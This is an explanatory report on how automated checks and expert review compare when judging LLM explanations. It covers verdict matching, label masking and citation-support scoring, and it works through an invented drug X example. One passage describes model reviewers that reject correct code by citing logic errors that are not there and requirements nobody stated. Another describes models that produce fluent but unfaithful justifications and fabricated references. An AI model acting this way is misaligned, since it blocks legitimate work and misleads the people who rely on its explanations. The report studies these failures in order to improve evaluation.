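# Automated versus human checking of LLM explanations

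## What is being checked when an explanation is checked

Many software systems ask a large language model (LLM) for a decision, called its prediction, and a written explanation. For example, a fact-checking system labels a claim "supported" or "not supported" and adds a few sentences on the evidence, and a code-review tool answers yes or no and describes the bug. Experts or software must check the explanation before anyone relies on it. Experts read it, which is called manual review. Software uses a fixed rule, a small classifier or a second language model to pass or reject it. "Correct" can mean at least four different things for an explanation, and how well the software's results agree with the experts' depends heavily on which one is meant.

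Camburu (2020), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, gives the usual reasons for wanting explanations. Patients and clients deserve a justification for decisions about them, and the law in some countries requires one. Doctors and judges need to know when to trust a system, and developers need to find its faults. A survey by Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues (2025), *Explainability of Large Language Models*, gives much the same reasons for LLMs. Explanations also change how well people work with a model. In an experiment with questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that participants were right 72.5% of the time when they saw an AI prediction with an LLM-written explanation, compared with 48.5% when they saw the prediction alone. Yet those same participants failed to correct more than half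 of the AI's wrong answers.

Having experts check explanations is slow and expensive. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) graded only a small subset of its legal explanations by hand because the work took so long. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of sepsis diagnosis in which seven physicians annotated just 18 explanations. Software is much faster. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* (2026) reports that Croxford and colleagues cut evaluation time by 96% relative to human experts in one clinical assessment task.

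### Four relations

An explanation can be "correct" in several senses, as an invented example shows. A user submits the claim "drug X halves stroke risk", and the model predicts "supported". Its explanation reads, "A randomised trial found that drug X halved the risk of stroke, so the claim is supported", and cites the trial. The trial is real, but it found that drug X halved the risk of heart attacks. A program that looks up the citation finds it, and a program that compares the explanation's conclusion with the prediction finds that the two agree. A cardiologist who opens the trial sees that it didn't measure strokes. *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) describes a scientific fact-checking set-up of this form, which takes a claim and its evidence and produces a verdict and an explanation.

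An explanation is consistent if its stated verdict, the conclusion its text expresses or implies, matches the prediction. The Drug X explanation passes this test, but real models sometimes fail it. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) asked five models whether short programs met a written requirement, then had GPT-4o compare each verdict with its rationale. Of the 61 contradictions in GPT-4o's own reviews, 93% paired a "no" with a rationale that argued the code was fine. Where the code really was fine, the explanation was right and the prediction wrong, so an explanation can be correct without being consistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash showed the opposite pattern, answering "yes" and then listing defects in 88% of its 147 contradictions. Outright contradiction is uncommon in some settings. In *SMARTER* (2025), a study of toxicity detection, GPT-4o-mini judged more than 96% of explanations to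 follow from their labels. A checker also needs a rule for vague explanations, which are borderline cases. The auditing prompt in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) counts an explanation as inconsistent if it is too vague to support its verdict.

Support is the relation between the explanation and the source it cites. The drug X explanation fails here because it cites a trial of heart attacks for a claim about strokes. An explanation can be true even if its citation doesn't support it. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a model that correctly answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany but cites a document about Berlin's night-life. An explanation can also report its source accurately and be false because the source is false. Citing retracted research carries this risk. Thelwall (2026),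 in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open-weight models the titles and abstracts of 161 high-profile retracted articles, and the models classified 82% to 88% of them as not retracted. A model with web access could look up the retraction, but a checker that only compares the explanation with the cited paper would still find full support.

Correctness depends on the facts of the case. What the explanation says has to be true, and it has to justify the right conclusion. The drug X explanation is incorrect because the trial never found what the explanation reports. Another trial could still show that the claim is true, in which case the prediction would be right but its explanation wrong. Thelwall found a similar case, in which Gemma 3 correctly said that a well-known superconductivity paper had been retracted but gave fabricated data as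 a reason, whereas the official notice refers to the origin of the materials, the measurements and the data processing. *Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 spotted falsified definitions about 96% of the time whether or not its reasoning mode was on, but its arguments were almost always right with reasoning on, while some were faulty with it off.

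The code-review study reports higher rates of right verdicts with wrong reasons, though the figures need careful reading. When models correctly rejected buggy code, their rationales described the bug's symptom in 91% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and benchmark, but matched the recorded type of bug in only 38% to 75%. GPT-4o did this grading too. In the study's example, a digit-counting loop stops when the number reaches 12. The model quoted the faulty condition and said that the loop should run until the number is 0, which is a fair diagnosis. This was graded as a mismatch because the model described the problem as missing logic, while the recorded type was a misused value. A programmer might well have accepted the explanation, so some of the gap probably comes from how the bugs were categorized.

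Finally, faithfulness is how well the explanation matches what led the model to its prediction. Nobody can determine this for drug X by reading the text. The model may have used the trial but confused two outcomes, or it may have relied on a vague association between drug X and strokes from its training and then cited the first trial that looked suitable. Wallat and colleagues call the second possibility post-rationalisation, and in their experiments up to 57% of citations showed it. For example, a model that learned in training that Berlin is the capital can cite a document containing that fact without using it, and its output would look the same as if it had used the document.

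*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes an explanation that failed when the question was changed. GPT-5.2 was asked whether a car should drive straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to drive straight on, and explained that with equal numbers it would avoid taking active measures. When the men and women were swapped, it chose to swerve. The first explanation was coherent and agreed with the first choice, but the principle it gave evidently did not determine that choice.

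An explanation can also be faithful to a model's reasoning and still be wrong. Camburu describes a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia, in whose training data asthma patients died less often because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them sooner. If a model relied on this pattern and produced the explanation "low risk, because the patient has asthma", the explanation would be faithful, but a doctor would be right to reject it.

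Published work does not use these terms uniformly, so two scores with the same name may measure different relations. Wallat and colleagues note that some of the literature on retrieval systems uses "faithfulness" for what this report calls support. In *Beyond Verdicts*, "verdict consistency" is the share of claims on which three runs of the same model gave the same verdict, regardless of the explanation.

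### Plausibility and faithfulness

An explanation's plausibility is how convincing it is to people, and its faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. The field's current use of this distinction goes back to *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), which took the two terms from earlier work by Herman and by Wiegreffe and Pinter. Much of the confusion between them arises because a convincing explanation feels like a true account of the model's reasoning. In the paper's worst case, a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a plausible but unfaithful explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's real reasons.

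Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to evaluate faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to recognise a faithful explanation would not need the explanation. Measuring whether people make better decisions with explanations than without them does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted content words, and their accuracy would rise, even though none of the highlights reflected what the model had relied on. The LSAT result above can be read the same way, as evidence that the explanations were useful but not that they were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg also thought perfect faithfulness was unattainable and wanted researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness.

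Given the sources and enough time, an expert can therefore judge an explanation's consistency, support and correctness, but checking its faithfulness requires experiments on the model. Expertise matters for the first three because, as Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Plausible to Actionable*, technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader of a medical explanation in which a doctor would see flawed reasoning. A layperson's approval of the drug X explanation is mostly evidence that it reads well. Havaldar and colleagues distinguish a further property, expert alignment, which is whether an explanation relies on the features that specialists use. A model might correctly predict sepsis from a patient's demeanour and explain this faithfully, but the explanation would lack expert alignment because clinicians would look at age and temperature.

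### How a sound manual review works

Comparing software with "expert judgement" only makes sense if the experts followed a protocol. The protocol starts with a codebook, a set of written instructions that defines each label and gives examples. Following the codebook for drug X, reviewers would open the cited trial, note which outcome it measured, and decide whether the result justifies the verdict, recording each answer separately. A single score doesn't show which of these checks failed. *Explainable Statute Prediction* used a scale from 0 to 2 on which an explanation got 0 for being unacceptable, incorrect or quite unclear, so a 0 could mean a legal error or bad prose. A codebook also needs a rule for partly correct explanations. When Camburu graded human-written explanations of why one sentence follows from another, an explanation that gave k of the n required arguments scored k/n.

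Reviewers then practise. In *Performance Evaluation of GPT-5, Grok 4, and DeepSeek R1*, a study of blood-count reports, four evaluators trained on 20 reports and repeated the exercise until they reached consensus and a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of at least 0.7.

At least two people should label each explanation, independently and blind. The three specialists in *Patient education for neuromyelitis optica spectrum disorder using large language models* each rated all 120 responses in random order, without knowing which model had written a response or how their colleagues had rated it. If the labels will be used to test an automatic check, reviewers should not see its result either, since a reviewer who has seen "pass" may read less suspiciously. In *FinReasoning* (2026), a benchmark for financial reports, experts saw the judge model's output alongside the answer and said whether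 that output was valid, for a 20% sample (11,400 cases). That is a reasonable way to audit a judge model at scale, but it does not produce independent labels.

Disagreements go to adjudication, in which the reviewers discuss the case or another expert decides it. *FinReasoning* used a sequence of review, judgment, consensus, recheck and revision. The statute study instead averaged its two evaluators' scores, which is quicker, but if one gives 0 and the other 2, the explanation gets a 1, which neither evaluator thinks is right. Even the adjudicated label is only a reference standard, because experts make mistakes.

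### False passes, false alarms and three uses of a check

An automatic check can make two kinds of error when measured against such labels. A false pass is a wrong explanation that the check accepts, and a false alarm is a correct explanation that it rejects. The drug X explanation is a false pass for any check that only compares the stated verdict with the prediction. The software makes that comparison correctly, but the cardiologist was asking a different question, so better software for the same comparison would not help.

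The rates of these errors depend on the denominator. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 explanations are wrong, and a check passes 30 of those along with 880 of the 900 correct ones. Its false-pass rate is 30%, but only about 3% of the explanations it passes (30 of 910) are wrong. Both figures are accurate, and a vendor would probably quote the lower one.

A stricter checker usually accepts less faulty work but rejects more correct work. In the code-review study, which had models check programs rather than explanations, GPT-4o accepted 3.7% of buggy programs and rejected 35.9% of correct ones on one benchmark when it answered only yes or no. When it also had to explain its answer, it accepted no buggy programs but rejected 74.1% of correct ones. In nearly half of their rationales for rejecting correct code, the five models reported a logic error that was not there, and in another 14% they cited requirements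 that nobody had stated. A judge model grading explanations could plausibly invent objections in the same way.

How much either error matters depends on what the check is for. The most ambitious use is to replace the reviewers. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a model may do so. The test needs at least three human annotators and 50 to 100 labelled items. It leaves out each annotator in turn and compares how closely the model and that person each agree with the remaining annotators, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. If the model does better than at least half of the annotators on this comparison, it may replace them. In the paper's experiments, at least one model passed on nine of ten datasets. The test measures the model only against the available annotators, so a model can pass and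 still miss drug X if none of them would open the trial.

A more modest use is filtering, where the check decides which explanations people see. *The Human Side of ML Engineering* reports a finding by Ahmed and colleagues that models could do 9% to 33% of manual annotation work in software engineering without significantly changing agreement between raters, provided that the model's confidence decided which items went to people. False alarms waste reading time, but someone eventually corrects them. False passes are worse because nobody looks at them again, so the only way to estimate their number is to have experts read a random sample of the explanations that passed. In *Peak-Detector* (2026), a system that explains which peaks in a physiological signal are real, rules verify the timestamps and amplitudes in every explanation, and people then review a random 250 per dataset.

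The remaining use is ranking systems, as Havaldar and colleagues do when they score different models' explanations for expert alignment. Individual checking errors matter less here as long as they affect the compared systems equally, but they may not. Suppose two systems each give correct explanations 80% of the time, and a check never rejects a correct one. If the check passes half of the first system's wrong explanations and all of the second's, perhaps because the second writes more fluently, it will score them 90% and 100% even though they are equally accurate.

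## Matching the explanation's verdict to the model's prediction

The easiest check to run on an explanation, called verdict match here, tests only its consistency. Software identifies the explanation's stated verdict and passes the explanation if that verdict equals the model's prediction, as it does for the drug X explanation. The check needs no expert and no access to the cited sources, so a company can run it on every output.

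Researchers have used versions of this check for years. In 2020, Kotonya and Toni compared an entailment model's coherence scores with human scores for explanations of fact-checks on public-health claims. An entailment model decides whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. In 2021, Wiegreffe and colleagues studied the association between labels and written explanations. Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) credit them for the main comparison in *PRIMEAPE*, which tests the check in more detail than the other work described below.

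### From explanation to match rate

The software first has to find the prediction. Developers usually ask the model for a fixed format, such as a last line reading "Verdict: supported", and a parser (a program with rules for finding that line) reads it. Models often don't follow the format. The twelve models in PRIMEAPE compared two responses to the same instruction and answered A, B or tie on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality. When they gave verdicts without explanations, 76.9% of their outputs followed the requested format exactly. A more tolerant parser, which accepted variants such as "Response A", recovered 90.5% of the verdicts. It still rejected missing answers, conflicting answers and templates that a model had copied without filling in.

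The stated verdict is harder to find because it is in ordinary prose. A keyword rule works for "so the claim is supported" but misreads "it would be wrong to call this claim supported". An entailment model handles more varied wording. The software writes each possible verdict as a sentence, and the entailment model scores how strongly the explanation implies each one. For drug X, the candidates would be "The claim is supported", "The claim is refuted" and "The evidence is insufficient", and the first would presumably score highest. Mikhailov and colleagues used three such sentences, which said that A was better, that B was better, or that they were equally good. They took the highest score even when all three were low, so their method returns a verdict even for a text that doesn't express one.

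Another option is to train a classifier for the task. *MentalLaMA* (Yang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) trained small classifiers to guess the label of a social-media post about mental health from the explanation alone. A judge model can also extract and compare in one step. *SMARTER* gave GPT-4o-mini a label and its explanation and asked it to answer with one word, either entail, contradict, neutral or undefined. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o marked each pair as consistent, contradictory or unclear, and was told not to judge the code itself. Without that instruction, a judge may mark a bad argument as inconsistent, and the score would then mix consistency with correctness.

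The software also has to normalise the wording, so that "true", "supported" and "the evidence confirms this" all count as the same verdict. This is difficult when the labels overlap. One dataset used by Yang and colleagues sorts causes of stress into categories, with separate labels for school and work, and for family and social relations. On expert-written explanations, their classifier for that dataset had a weighted F1 of 86.6% (a score out of 100% that penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels), compared with over 94% for the other nine datasets. Some of the mismatches there probably come from the labels rather than the explanations.

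The match rate is the number of matches divided by the number of explanations checked, and it can change a lot depending on how developers treat unreadable outputs. Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, of which 720 match and 100 have no readable prediction. Its match rate is 80% if the developers leave out the unreadable outputs and 72% if they count them as failures. Mikhailov and colleagues leave them out of their match rate, which they call self-consistency. They also give A, B and tie equal weight, so that a judge can't get a high score from the most common verdict alone.

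### What a mismatch reveals

Many mismatches point to real faults. The two small models in *SMARTER* labelled posts as hateful, offensive or normal, among other categories, and contradicted themselves in different ways. The Llama model tended to describe something offensive in a post and then label the post normal. The T5 model usually gave a label at the start of the explanation and rejected it at the end. On a harder task with six kinds of implicit hate, both models sometimes justified one label with the definition of another. A moderator reading any of these explanations would not know what the system had concluded.

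Comparing the explanation's verdict with the model's prediction also catches some garbled output. In the mental-health study, where ChatGPT wrote the explanations, one response gave "relationship" as the cause of a poster's distress and then, a word later, "medication". Another gave "no" as the answer to whether the poster was lonely, then began its reasoning with "yes".

An explanation can contradict its label because the label is wrong. Yang and colleagues gave ChatGPT posts with labels from an existing dataset and asked it to explain each label. One tweet, about when to take a pregnancy test, was labeled "PTSD". ChatGPT replied that the label was wrong because nothing in the tweet suggested a mental disorder. The dataset's creators had assigned its labels by an automatic clustering method, and ChatGPT agreed with fewer than 70% of them. Verdict match would wrongly reject ChatGPT's reply,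 and a system that discarded mismatches would lose a useful correction, so it is safer to send them to a reviewer.

### Why a coherent defence of a wrong prediction passes

Verdict match compares the model's prediction with the text of the explanation and doesn't use the case itself. If a model labels a false claim "supported" and writes a fluent argument for that label, the two agree and the explanation passes.

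Language models can write such an argument for almost any label. *EVADE* (Zuo, Plank and Peng, 2025) gave four open-weight models 500 pairs of sentences with three possible labels: the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. It asked the models to explain every label but let them decline when a label had no reasonable justification. Three of the models each explained an average of 3.00 labels per pair and the fourth explained 2.87, while human experts had explained 1.76 for the same pairs. *SMARTER* had its models write explanations for labels known to be wrong, then used these as training examples of what to avoid.

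Verdict matching can pass many errors. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, GPT-4o was asked for a verdict and an explanation, and it wrongly rejected 58.5% of the 164 correct programs in the HumanEval benchmark, or about 96 programs. GPT-4o also graded the explanations. Across all the HumanEval reviews under that prompt, including those of buggy programs, it found only 11 explanations that contradicted their verdict or were too unclear to support it. Even if all 11 belonged to wrongful rejections, about 85 of the 96 argued consistently for a wrong verdict, and verdict matching would have passed them. The paper reports no human check of the grades, so the 11 may be an undercount, but only a very large undercount would change the conclusion.

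Other models contradicted themselves more. The same grader found 185 inconsistent explanations from Gemini 2.0 Flash across three benchmarks, against 24 from GPT-4o. If it graded a response for each of the roughly 1,400 programs, these are rates of about 13% and 2%. Yet Gemini wrongly rejected only 23.2% of the correct HumanEval programs under that prompt, far fewer than GPT-4o. Anyone who ranked the two reviewers by match rate would have preferred the one that rejected more good code. (GPT-4o did accept fewer buggy programs.)

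An explanation can also be wrong when the verdict is right. In the same study, models that correctly rejected a buggy program often named the wrong type of bug. They named the right type in 81% of explanations when the program lacked a necessary step, but a wrong type in 55% when it contained an unnecessary one. Perhaps models tend to describe any bug as something missing. Verdict match would treat all these explanations alike, since even one that points to the wrong line supports the verdict that the code is faulty.

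### How human readers compared with the entailment model

PRIMEAPE measured what happens when a judge's verdict is wrong. Fifteen annotators compared 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages and wrote a reason for each choice. The twelve judge models then judged the same pairs, giving a short rationale before each verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues used an entailment model to infer a verdict from each rationale, then compared it with the judge's verdict and with the human choice.

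The researchers first tested the entailment model on the human-written reasons. It recovered the annotator's choice 81% to 88% of the time in six languages, but only 56% of the time in Yoruba. It classified all 13 of the Yoruba reasons that called response B "the best in every respect" as favouring A, so the researchers left Yoruba out of the results that follow.

When a judge disagreed with the human label, its rationale implied its own verdict 65.8% of the time, whether it assessed all five criteria together or one at a time. When the judge agreed with the human label, the figures were 77.1% and 75.7%, respectively. Rationales for wrong verdicts implied the correct verdict in only 17% to 18% of cases. The researchers note that much of that gap is automatic, because a rationale that implies the judge's verdict cannot also imply a different one.

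The entailment model makes mistakes, so the researchers also read 390 of the judges' rationales, in English, Norwegian and Urdu. Without seeing the instruction or the two responses, they labelled each rationale A, B, tie or "can't tell". About half of the rationales accompanied wrong verdicts. For these, the readers chose the judge's wrong verdict 87% of the time and the correct one 2% of the time, while the entailment model chose them 70% and 14% of the time. Readers from outside the project would have been better, but the researchers seem to have been reliable. When two of them read the same rationale, they agreed 92% of the time (a Cohen's kappa of 0.88), and they chose the right label for 99% of 75 human-written rationales mixed in as a control.

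Human readers also recovered the judge's verdict from 84.7% of the rationales for correct verdicts, slightly less than the 86.6% for wrong ones. Verdict match therefore did not help identify correct verdicts, even when people read the rationales. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 verdicts are wrong. At these rates, the check would pass 346 wrong verdicts and 508 correct ones, so about 41% of the verdicts that passed would be wrong, compared with 40% before the check. If the entailment model read the rationales instead, about 37% of the verdicts that passed would be wrong. This small improvement appears to come from the entailment model misreading more of the rationales for wrong verdicts, and a better model would remove it.

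Misreadings also affect comparisons between judges. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest match rate, 86.9%, but part of its lead may be due to clearer prose. The entailment model agreed with the human readers on 95% of Gemini's rationales and only 54% of Qwen3-32B's, though these agreement rates are based on 24 to 39 rationales per judge. The entailment model's confidence partly predicts such errors. It agreed with the readers 83.6% of the time when its top score was at least 0.5 and 60.5% of the time otherwise, so a developer could send the low-scoring explanations to people to check.

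A verdict counts as "correct" in this study if it agrees with a human preference label, which is a weaker standard than being right about whether a program works or what a trial measured. One annotator labelled each pair and someone else then reviewed the label, so the researchers could not measure how often two annotators would have agreed. Annotators called 95.1% of the French pairs ties on naturalness but only 2.5% of the Hindi pairs, and at least some of this difference probably reflects the annotators' habits. Some of the "wrong" verdicts may therefore be reasonable opinions, which makes the judges' error rates uncertain. The check still fails, because it passed rationales at about the same rate whether or not the verdict matched the label. The code-review study found similarly coherent defences of wrong verdicts, and it used tests to determine whether a program was correct. In PRIMEAPE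 the judges also shared many of their errors, so comparing their verdicts would not reliably expose a wrong one.

### Label leakage and masking

An explanation can pass verdict match without giving any reasons. For example, "The claim is supported because the evidence supports it" states a verdict but doesn't justify it. In this problem, called label leakage, the explanation contains the wording of the label, and the software reads the verdict from that wording alone. A high match rate could then mean only that the explanations repeat the model's predicted labels.

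Masking tests whether an explanation gives reasons for its verdict or only states it. The software deletes the words that announce the verdict and tries to recover the verdict from the rest. Without "so the claim is supported", the explanation about drug X still reports that the drug halved the risk of stroke in a trial, which implies the same verdict. The circular explanation would have no text left from which to recover the verdict.

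Mikhailov and colleagues tried two masks. The first removed only explicit labels such as "Evaluation: B" and changed almost nothing, because few rationales contained them. The second removed every sentence with a word such as "better", "preferred", "equally" or "tie". It altered 28.3% of the rationales, and the researchers excluded the 6.5% left with fewer than three words or symbols. Among the remaining rationales, the overall match rate fell from 70.7% to 64.3%. For wrong verdicts it fell from 64.4% to 59.0%, while the share implying the human label rose from 18.7% to 22.5%. Guessing among three verdicts would give about 33%, so most of the judges' rationales contained something besides the label that pointed to their verdict, even when it was wrong.

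Masking is imprecise, though. The second mask would delete a real reason such as "better sentence structure" but keep "Response B is more natural", which states a verdict without using a listed word. Masking can also leave the entailment model with no clear verdict. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro preferred response B, a description of a survey tool, while the human annotator preferred response A. The mask removed Gemini's opening sentence and left its criticism that A's list was imprecise, which most readers would take as an argument for B. The entailment model scored all three verdicts close to zero, but A happened to score highest, so the software counted the masked rationale as agreeing with the human. Some of the rise from 18.7% to 22.5% may be noise of this kind.

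An explanation that passes a masked check has content that favours its verdict, but that content may be false, as it is for drug X. One result in PRIMEAPE hints that content could separate good rationales from bad ones. The researchers used the entailment model to estimate how much of the human annotator's reasoning each judge's rationale covered. The scores averaged 36% to 39% for correct verdicts and 21% to 23% for wrong ones. The researchers did not validate these scores against human judgement, and the method needs a human-written reason for every case, which is the work that automatic checking is supposed to save.

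### What other human comparisons tested

Several studies report that people agreed with their consistency checks, but this agreement doesn't show that the explanations were good. In *SMARTER*, one author and GPT-4o-mini followed the same instructions to judge whether each of 150 explanations fitted its label, and they agreed almost perfectly, with a kappa of 0.92. Nearly all of the explanations fitted their labels, yet the models' predictions reached a macro-F1 (the average F1 across the labels) of only 0.59 to 0.69, so many of these consistent explanations must have defended wrong labels. Since so few explanations were inconsistent, a random sample of 150 would also contain only a handful of them, too few to show how often GPT-4o-mini misses one.

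The same project asked 14 crowdworkers which of two models better explained the labels of 342 posts. They preferred Llama's explanation for 74.5% of posts labeled normal and had no clear preference for the other labels. The researchers had given both models the correct label, so the comparison did not cover explanations of wrong predictions.

Yang and colleagues evaluated their set of 105,000 explanations in two ways. Their classifiers recovered the labels from held-out explanations with a weighted F1 above 93.5%, though they were trained on unmasked text, so restated labels may explain part of that score. Three doctoral students in quantitative psychology also rated 200 explanations from 0 to 3 on several scales, and most explanations scored above 2.5 for consistency and above 2 for reliability. The reliability scale covers invented symptoms and faulty reasoning, which verdict matching does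 not measure. But the researchers did not compare the two sets of results explanation by explanation, so the results don't show whether the explanations the classifiers misclassified were also the ones the students rated lower. The two measures of consistency also differ, because the students' scale included readability and error-free writing.

Zuo and colleagues used consistency to find wrong labels in a dataset. The models explained every label, then scored from 0 to 1 how well each explanation supported its label. The researchers treated a label as an error if all its explanations scored below a threshold. For comparison, four human experts had labeled the data, written their own explanations, and later reread them. A label counted as a human error if the experts no longer accepted any of the explanations they had written for it. This tests whether the models and the experts flagged the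 same labels. The experts did not rate the models' explanations, so the study cannot show how often a model approved a bad one.

The results depended on the size of the model and on what it was shown. When the models scored one explanation at a time, their average scores were high, between 0.71 and 0.85. The averages fell when a model was shown all its own explanations for a pair together, including those for rival labels. Llama 8B's average, for example, fell from 0.80 to 0.50. The researchers also had each model rank the experts' labels from most to least suspect. A random ranking would place about 15 real errors in the top 100. The two smaller models placed between 12 and 21 there, depending on what they were shown. Llama 70B did best, with 31, when it could compare the explanations that all four models had written for every label.

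## Scoring the evidence an explanation cites

Verdict match passes the drug X explanation because this check never uses the trial, whereas an evidence score does. Software collects the passages that an explanation cites, then scores whether they are the right passages and whether they support what the explanation says about them. Whether this catches the error about strokes depends on which of these properties the score measures.

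A source exists if it is real and the reference leads to it. It is relevant if it concerns the same subject as the sentence that cites it, and it supports the sentence if the cited passage implies it. Evidence is decisive if it settles the case, given everything else that is known. The drug X trial exists, and most people would call it relevant, since it tested drug X on a cardiovascular disease, but it does not support the sentence that cites it because it did not measure strokes. Even if it had, it might not be decisive, because one small trial cannot settle a claim that several larger ones contradict.

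Current models are much better at citing sources that exist and are relevant than at citing sources that support their statements. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models write research reports with web links. For the 11 proprietary models, at least 94% of the links worked and over 80% of the pages were on topic, but the pages supported only 39% to 77% of the statements attributed to them. More searching reduced support. When the researchers raised GPT-5.4's limit from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79% to 17%, while the shares of working links and relevant pages stayed above 95%.

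A judge model produced those relevance and support scores. The researchers calibrated its support judgements by reviewing 50 to 100 of them by hand, so the percentages depend heavily on that one model. They also depend on how the software pairs sentences with links. It assigned a link at the end of a passage to all the preceding unlinked sentences, some of which may not have been meant to cite that page.

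### Checking that a source exists

A reference's existence is easiest to check when it has an identifier. In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) told Claude Opus 4.6 to cite an identifier from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, for every claim it made about 36 cases of rare neuromuscular disease. Of the 577 different identifiers it gave, 34 did not exist, 455 belonged to papers in unrelated fields, and 88 led to papers on neuromuscular disease. An existence check would have passed 94% of these references. A busy doctor who looked up a few would probably have found real papers and might have been falsely reassured.

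References without identifiers are harder to check. Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, looked up models' references to scientific papers, medical reviews and American court decisions in five databases. On a hand-checked sample, the automatic result agreed with the labels of a single annotator, who had not seen it, only 46% of the time. Databases are incomplete, so a missing work may be invented or just not indexed, and Naboulsi therefore counts a court decision missing from the case-law database as unverifiable rather than fabricated. Positive results can also mislead. Naboulsi had planned to accept every reference that the databases confirmed, but this rule failed on the study's data, and some of the references needed a second look. A lookup also can't show whether a real work supports the claim it is cited for.

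A checker also needs a rule for references that mix real and false details. Naboulsi treats a wrong year or journal as a mistake in citing a real work, but a real title with another work's authors as a fabrication, because no such work exists. By the same reasoning, a real case name followed by the volume and page number of a different case is a fabrication, though software that searched only for the name would pass it.

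Piccioli, Santin and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgments to Issues*, found a similar gap in a more careful filter. They had DeepSeek V3 read Italian tax-court judgments and list the issues the court decided, with the laws, cases and principles behind each decision. The filter then searched the judgment for every reference, first by its wording, then by a standard legal identifier, and finally by its number and year appearing close together. Two experts with doctorates in tax law labelled the results for 50 judgments and found that 31 of the model's 264 references were missing from the judgment or were not really legal principles. The filter removed 29 of these, along with 7 good references. The two it missed were invented cases that named the wrong court but had a number and year matching figures in the judgment.

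### Overlap with expert-marked evidence

One way to score relevance is to have experts mark the right evidence for each case in advance. Software then counts how much of it the explanation cites, using three standard measures:

precision = cited passages that experts marked ÷ all cited passages

recall = cited passages that experts marked ÷ all marked passages

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

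Precision falls when an explanation cites passages that human annotators didn't mark, and recall falls when it leaves out passages they did. F1 is high only if both are high. Xing, Baldwin and Lau (2024), in *Evaluating Evidence Attribution in Generated Fact Checking Explanations*, used these measures to compare the evidence GPT-4 chose for 100 political fact-checks with the passages annotators selected. GPT-4 averaged a precision of 0.40, a recall of 0.75 and an F1 of 0.47. It chose about five passages per claim to the annotators' three, so it found most of the marked evidence but also included many unmarked passages. Today's models may well choose better, but the scoring method has a problem that a better model would not fix.

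Often more than one set of passages is enough to settle a claim. In the dataset that Xing and colleagues used, passages 8 and 10 might be enough for a claim, and so might passages 6, 7 and 8. The researchers picked one set at random as the reference. If they picked 8 and 10, an explanation that cites 6, 7 and 8 has a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1/2 and an F1 of 0.4, even though its evidence is sufficient. Scoring the explanation against each valid set and keeping the best result would give it an F1 of 1. But that only helps if the annotators found all the valid sets, which is unlikely when the evidence could come from anywhere on the web. Low precision is therefore a reason to have someone read the cited passages that aren't in the reference before calling them wrong.

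Overlap also doesn't measure whether the explanation describes its evidence accurately. If a cardiologist had marked two stroke trials for the drug X claim, the explanation would rightly score zero for citing neither. But suppose the heart-attack trial it cited had also counted strokes and found no effect. The cardiologist would have marked that trial as evidence against the claim, and the explanation would get full precision for citing it despite misreporting its result.

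The Italian study measured both problems. For each issue, the experts listed the relevant references before looking at the model's list. On the 20 judgments that both experts labelled, their lists agreed with an F1 of 97%, so the task left little room for opinion. The model's F1 against either expert was about 74%. Fewer than 1% of the references that passed the filter were fabricated, but about 28% of those for the 20 shared judgments were not on the experts' lists. Most of these were in the judgment but irrelevant to the issue. The model may have taken some of them from the sections that summarise the parties' arguments, where Piccioli and colleagues note that lawyers often cite cases the court never takes up.

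The experts also read the model's reasons for citing particular references. About one in five of these reasons did not match how the court had used the source. An overlap score would give such a reference full credit if the source was on the experts' list.

### Judging support sentence by sentence

The other main method does not need marked evidence. The software pairs each sentence with each passage that it cites, and a person, an entailment model or a judge model grades the pair. A common scale gives 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. (The TREC evaluation campaign used three such grades to compare human and model judgements of support.) The grades can be combined into weighted versions of precision and recall:

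weighted precision = sum of the grades ÷ number of sentence–citation pairs

weighted recall = sum of each sentence's best grade ÷ number of sentences that need evidence

Suppose the drug X explanation were longer and had three sentences, the first two citing the trial.

| Sentence | Cites the trial? | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| A randomised trial compared drug X with a placebo. | Yes | 1 |
| The drug halved the risk of stroke and caused few side effects. | Yes | 0.5, for the side effects only |
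| Doctors already prescribe it to prevent strokes. | No | 0, in recall only |

The weighted precision is 1.5 ÷ 2 = 0.75, the weighted recall is 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5, and the F1 is 0.6. These scores are fairly high even though the explanation's central claim is false. If the model padded its answer with two more sentences that correctly reported the trial's dosage and number of patients, precision would rise to 3.5 ÷ 4, or about 0.88, and recall to 3.5 ÷ 5 = 0.7.

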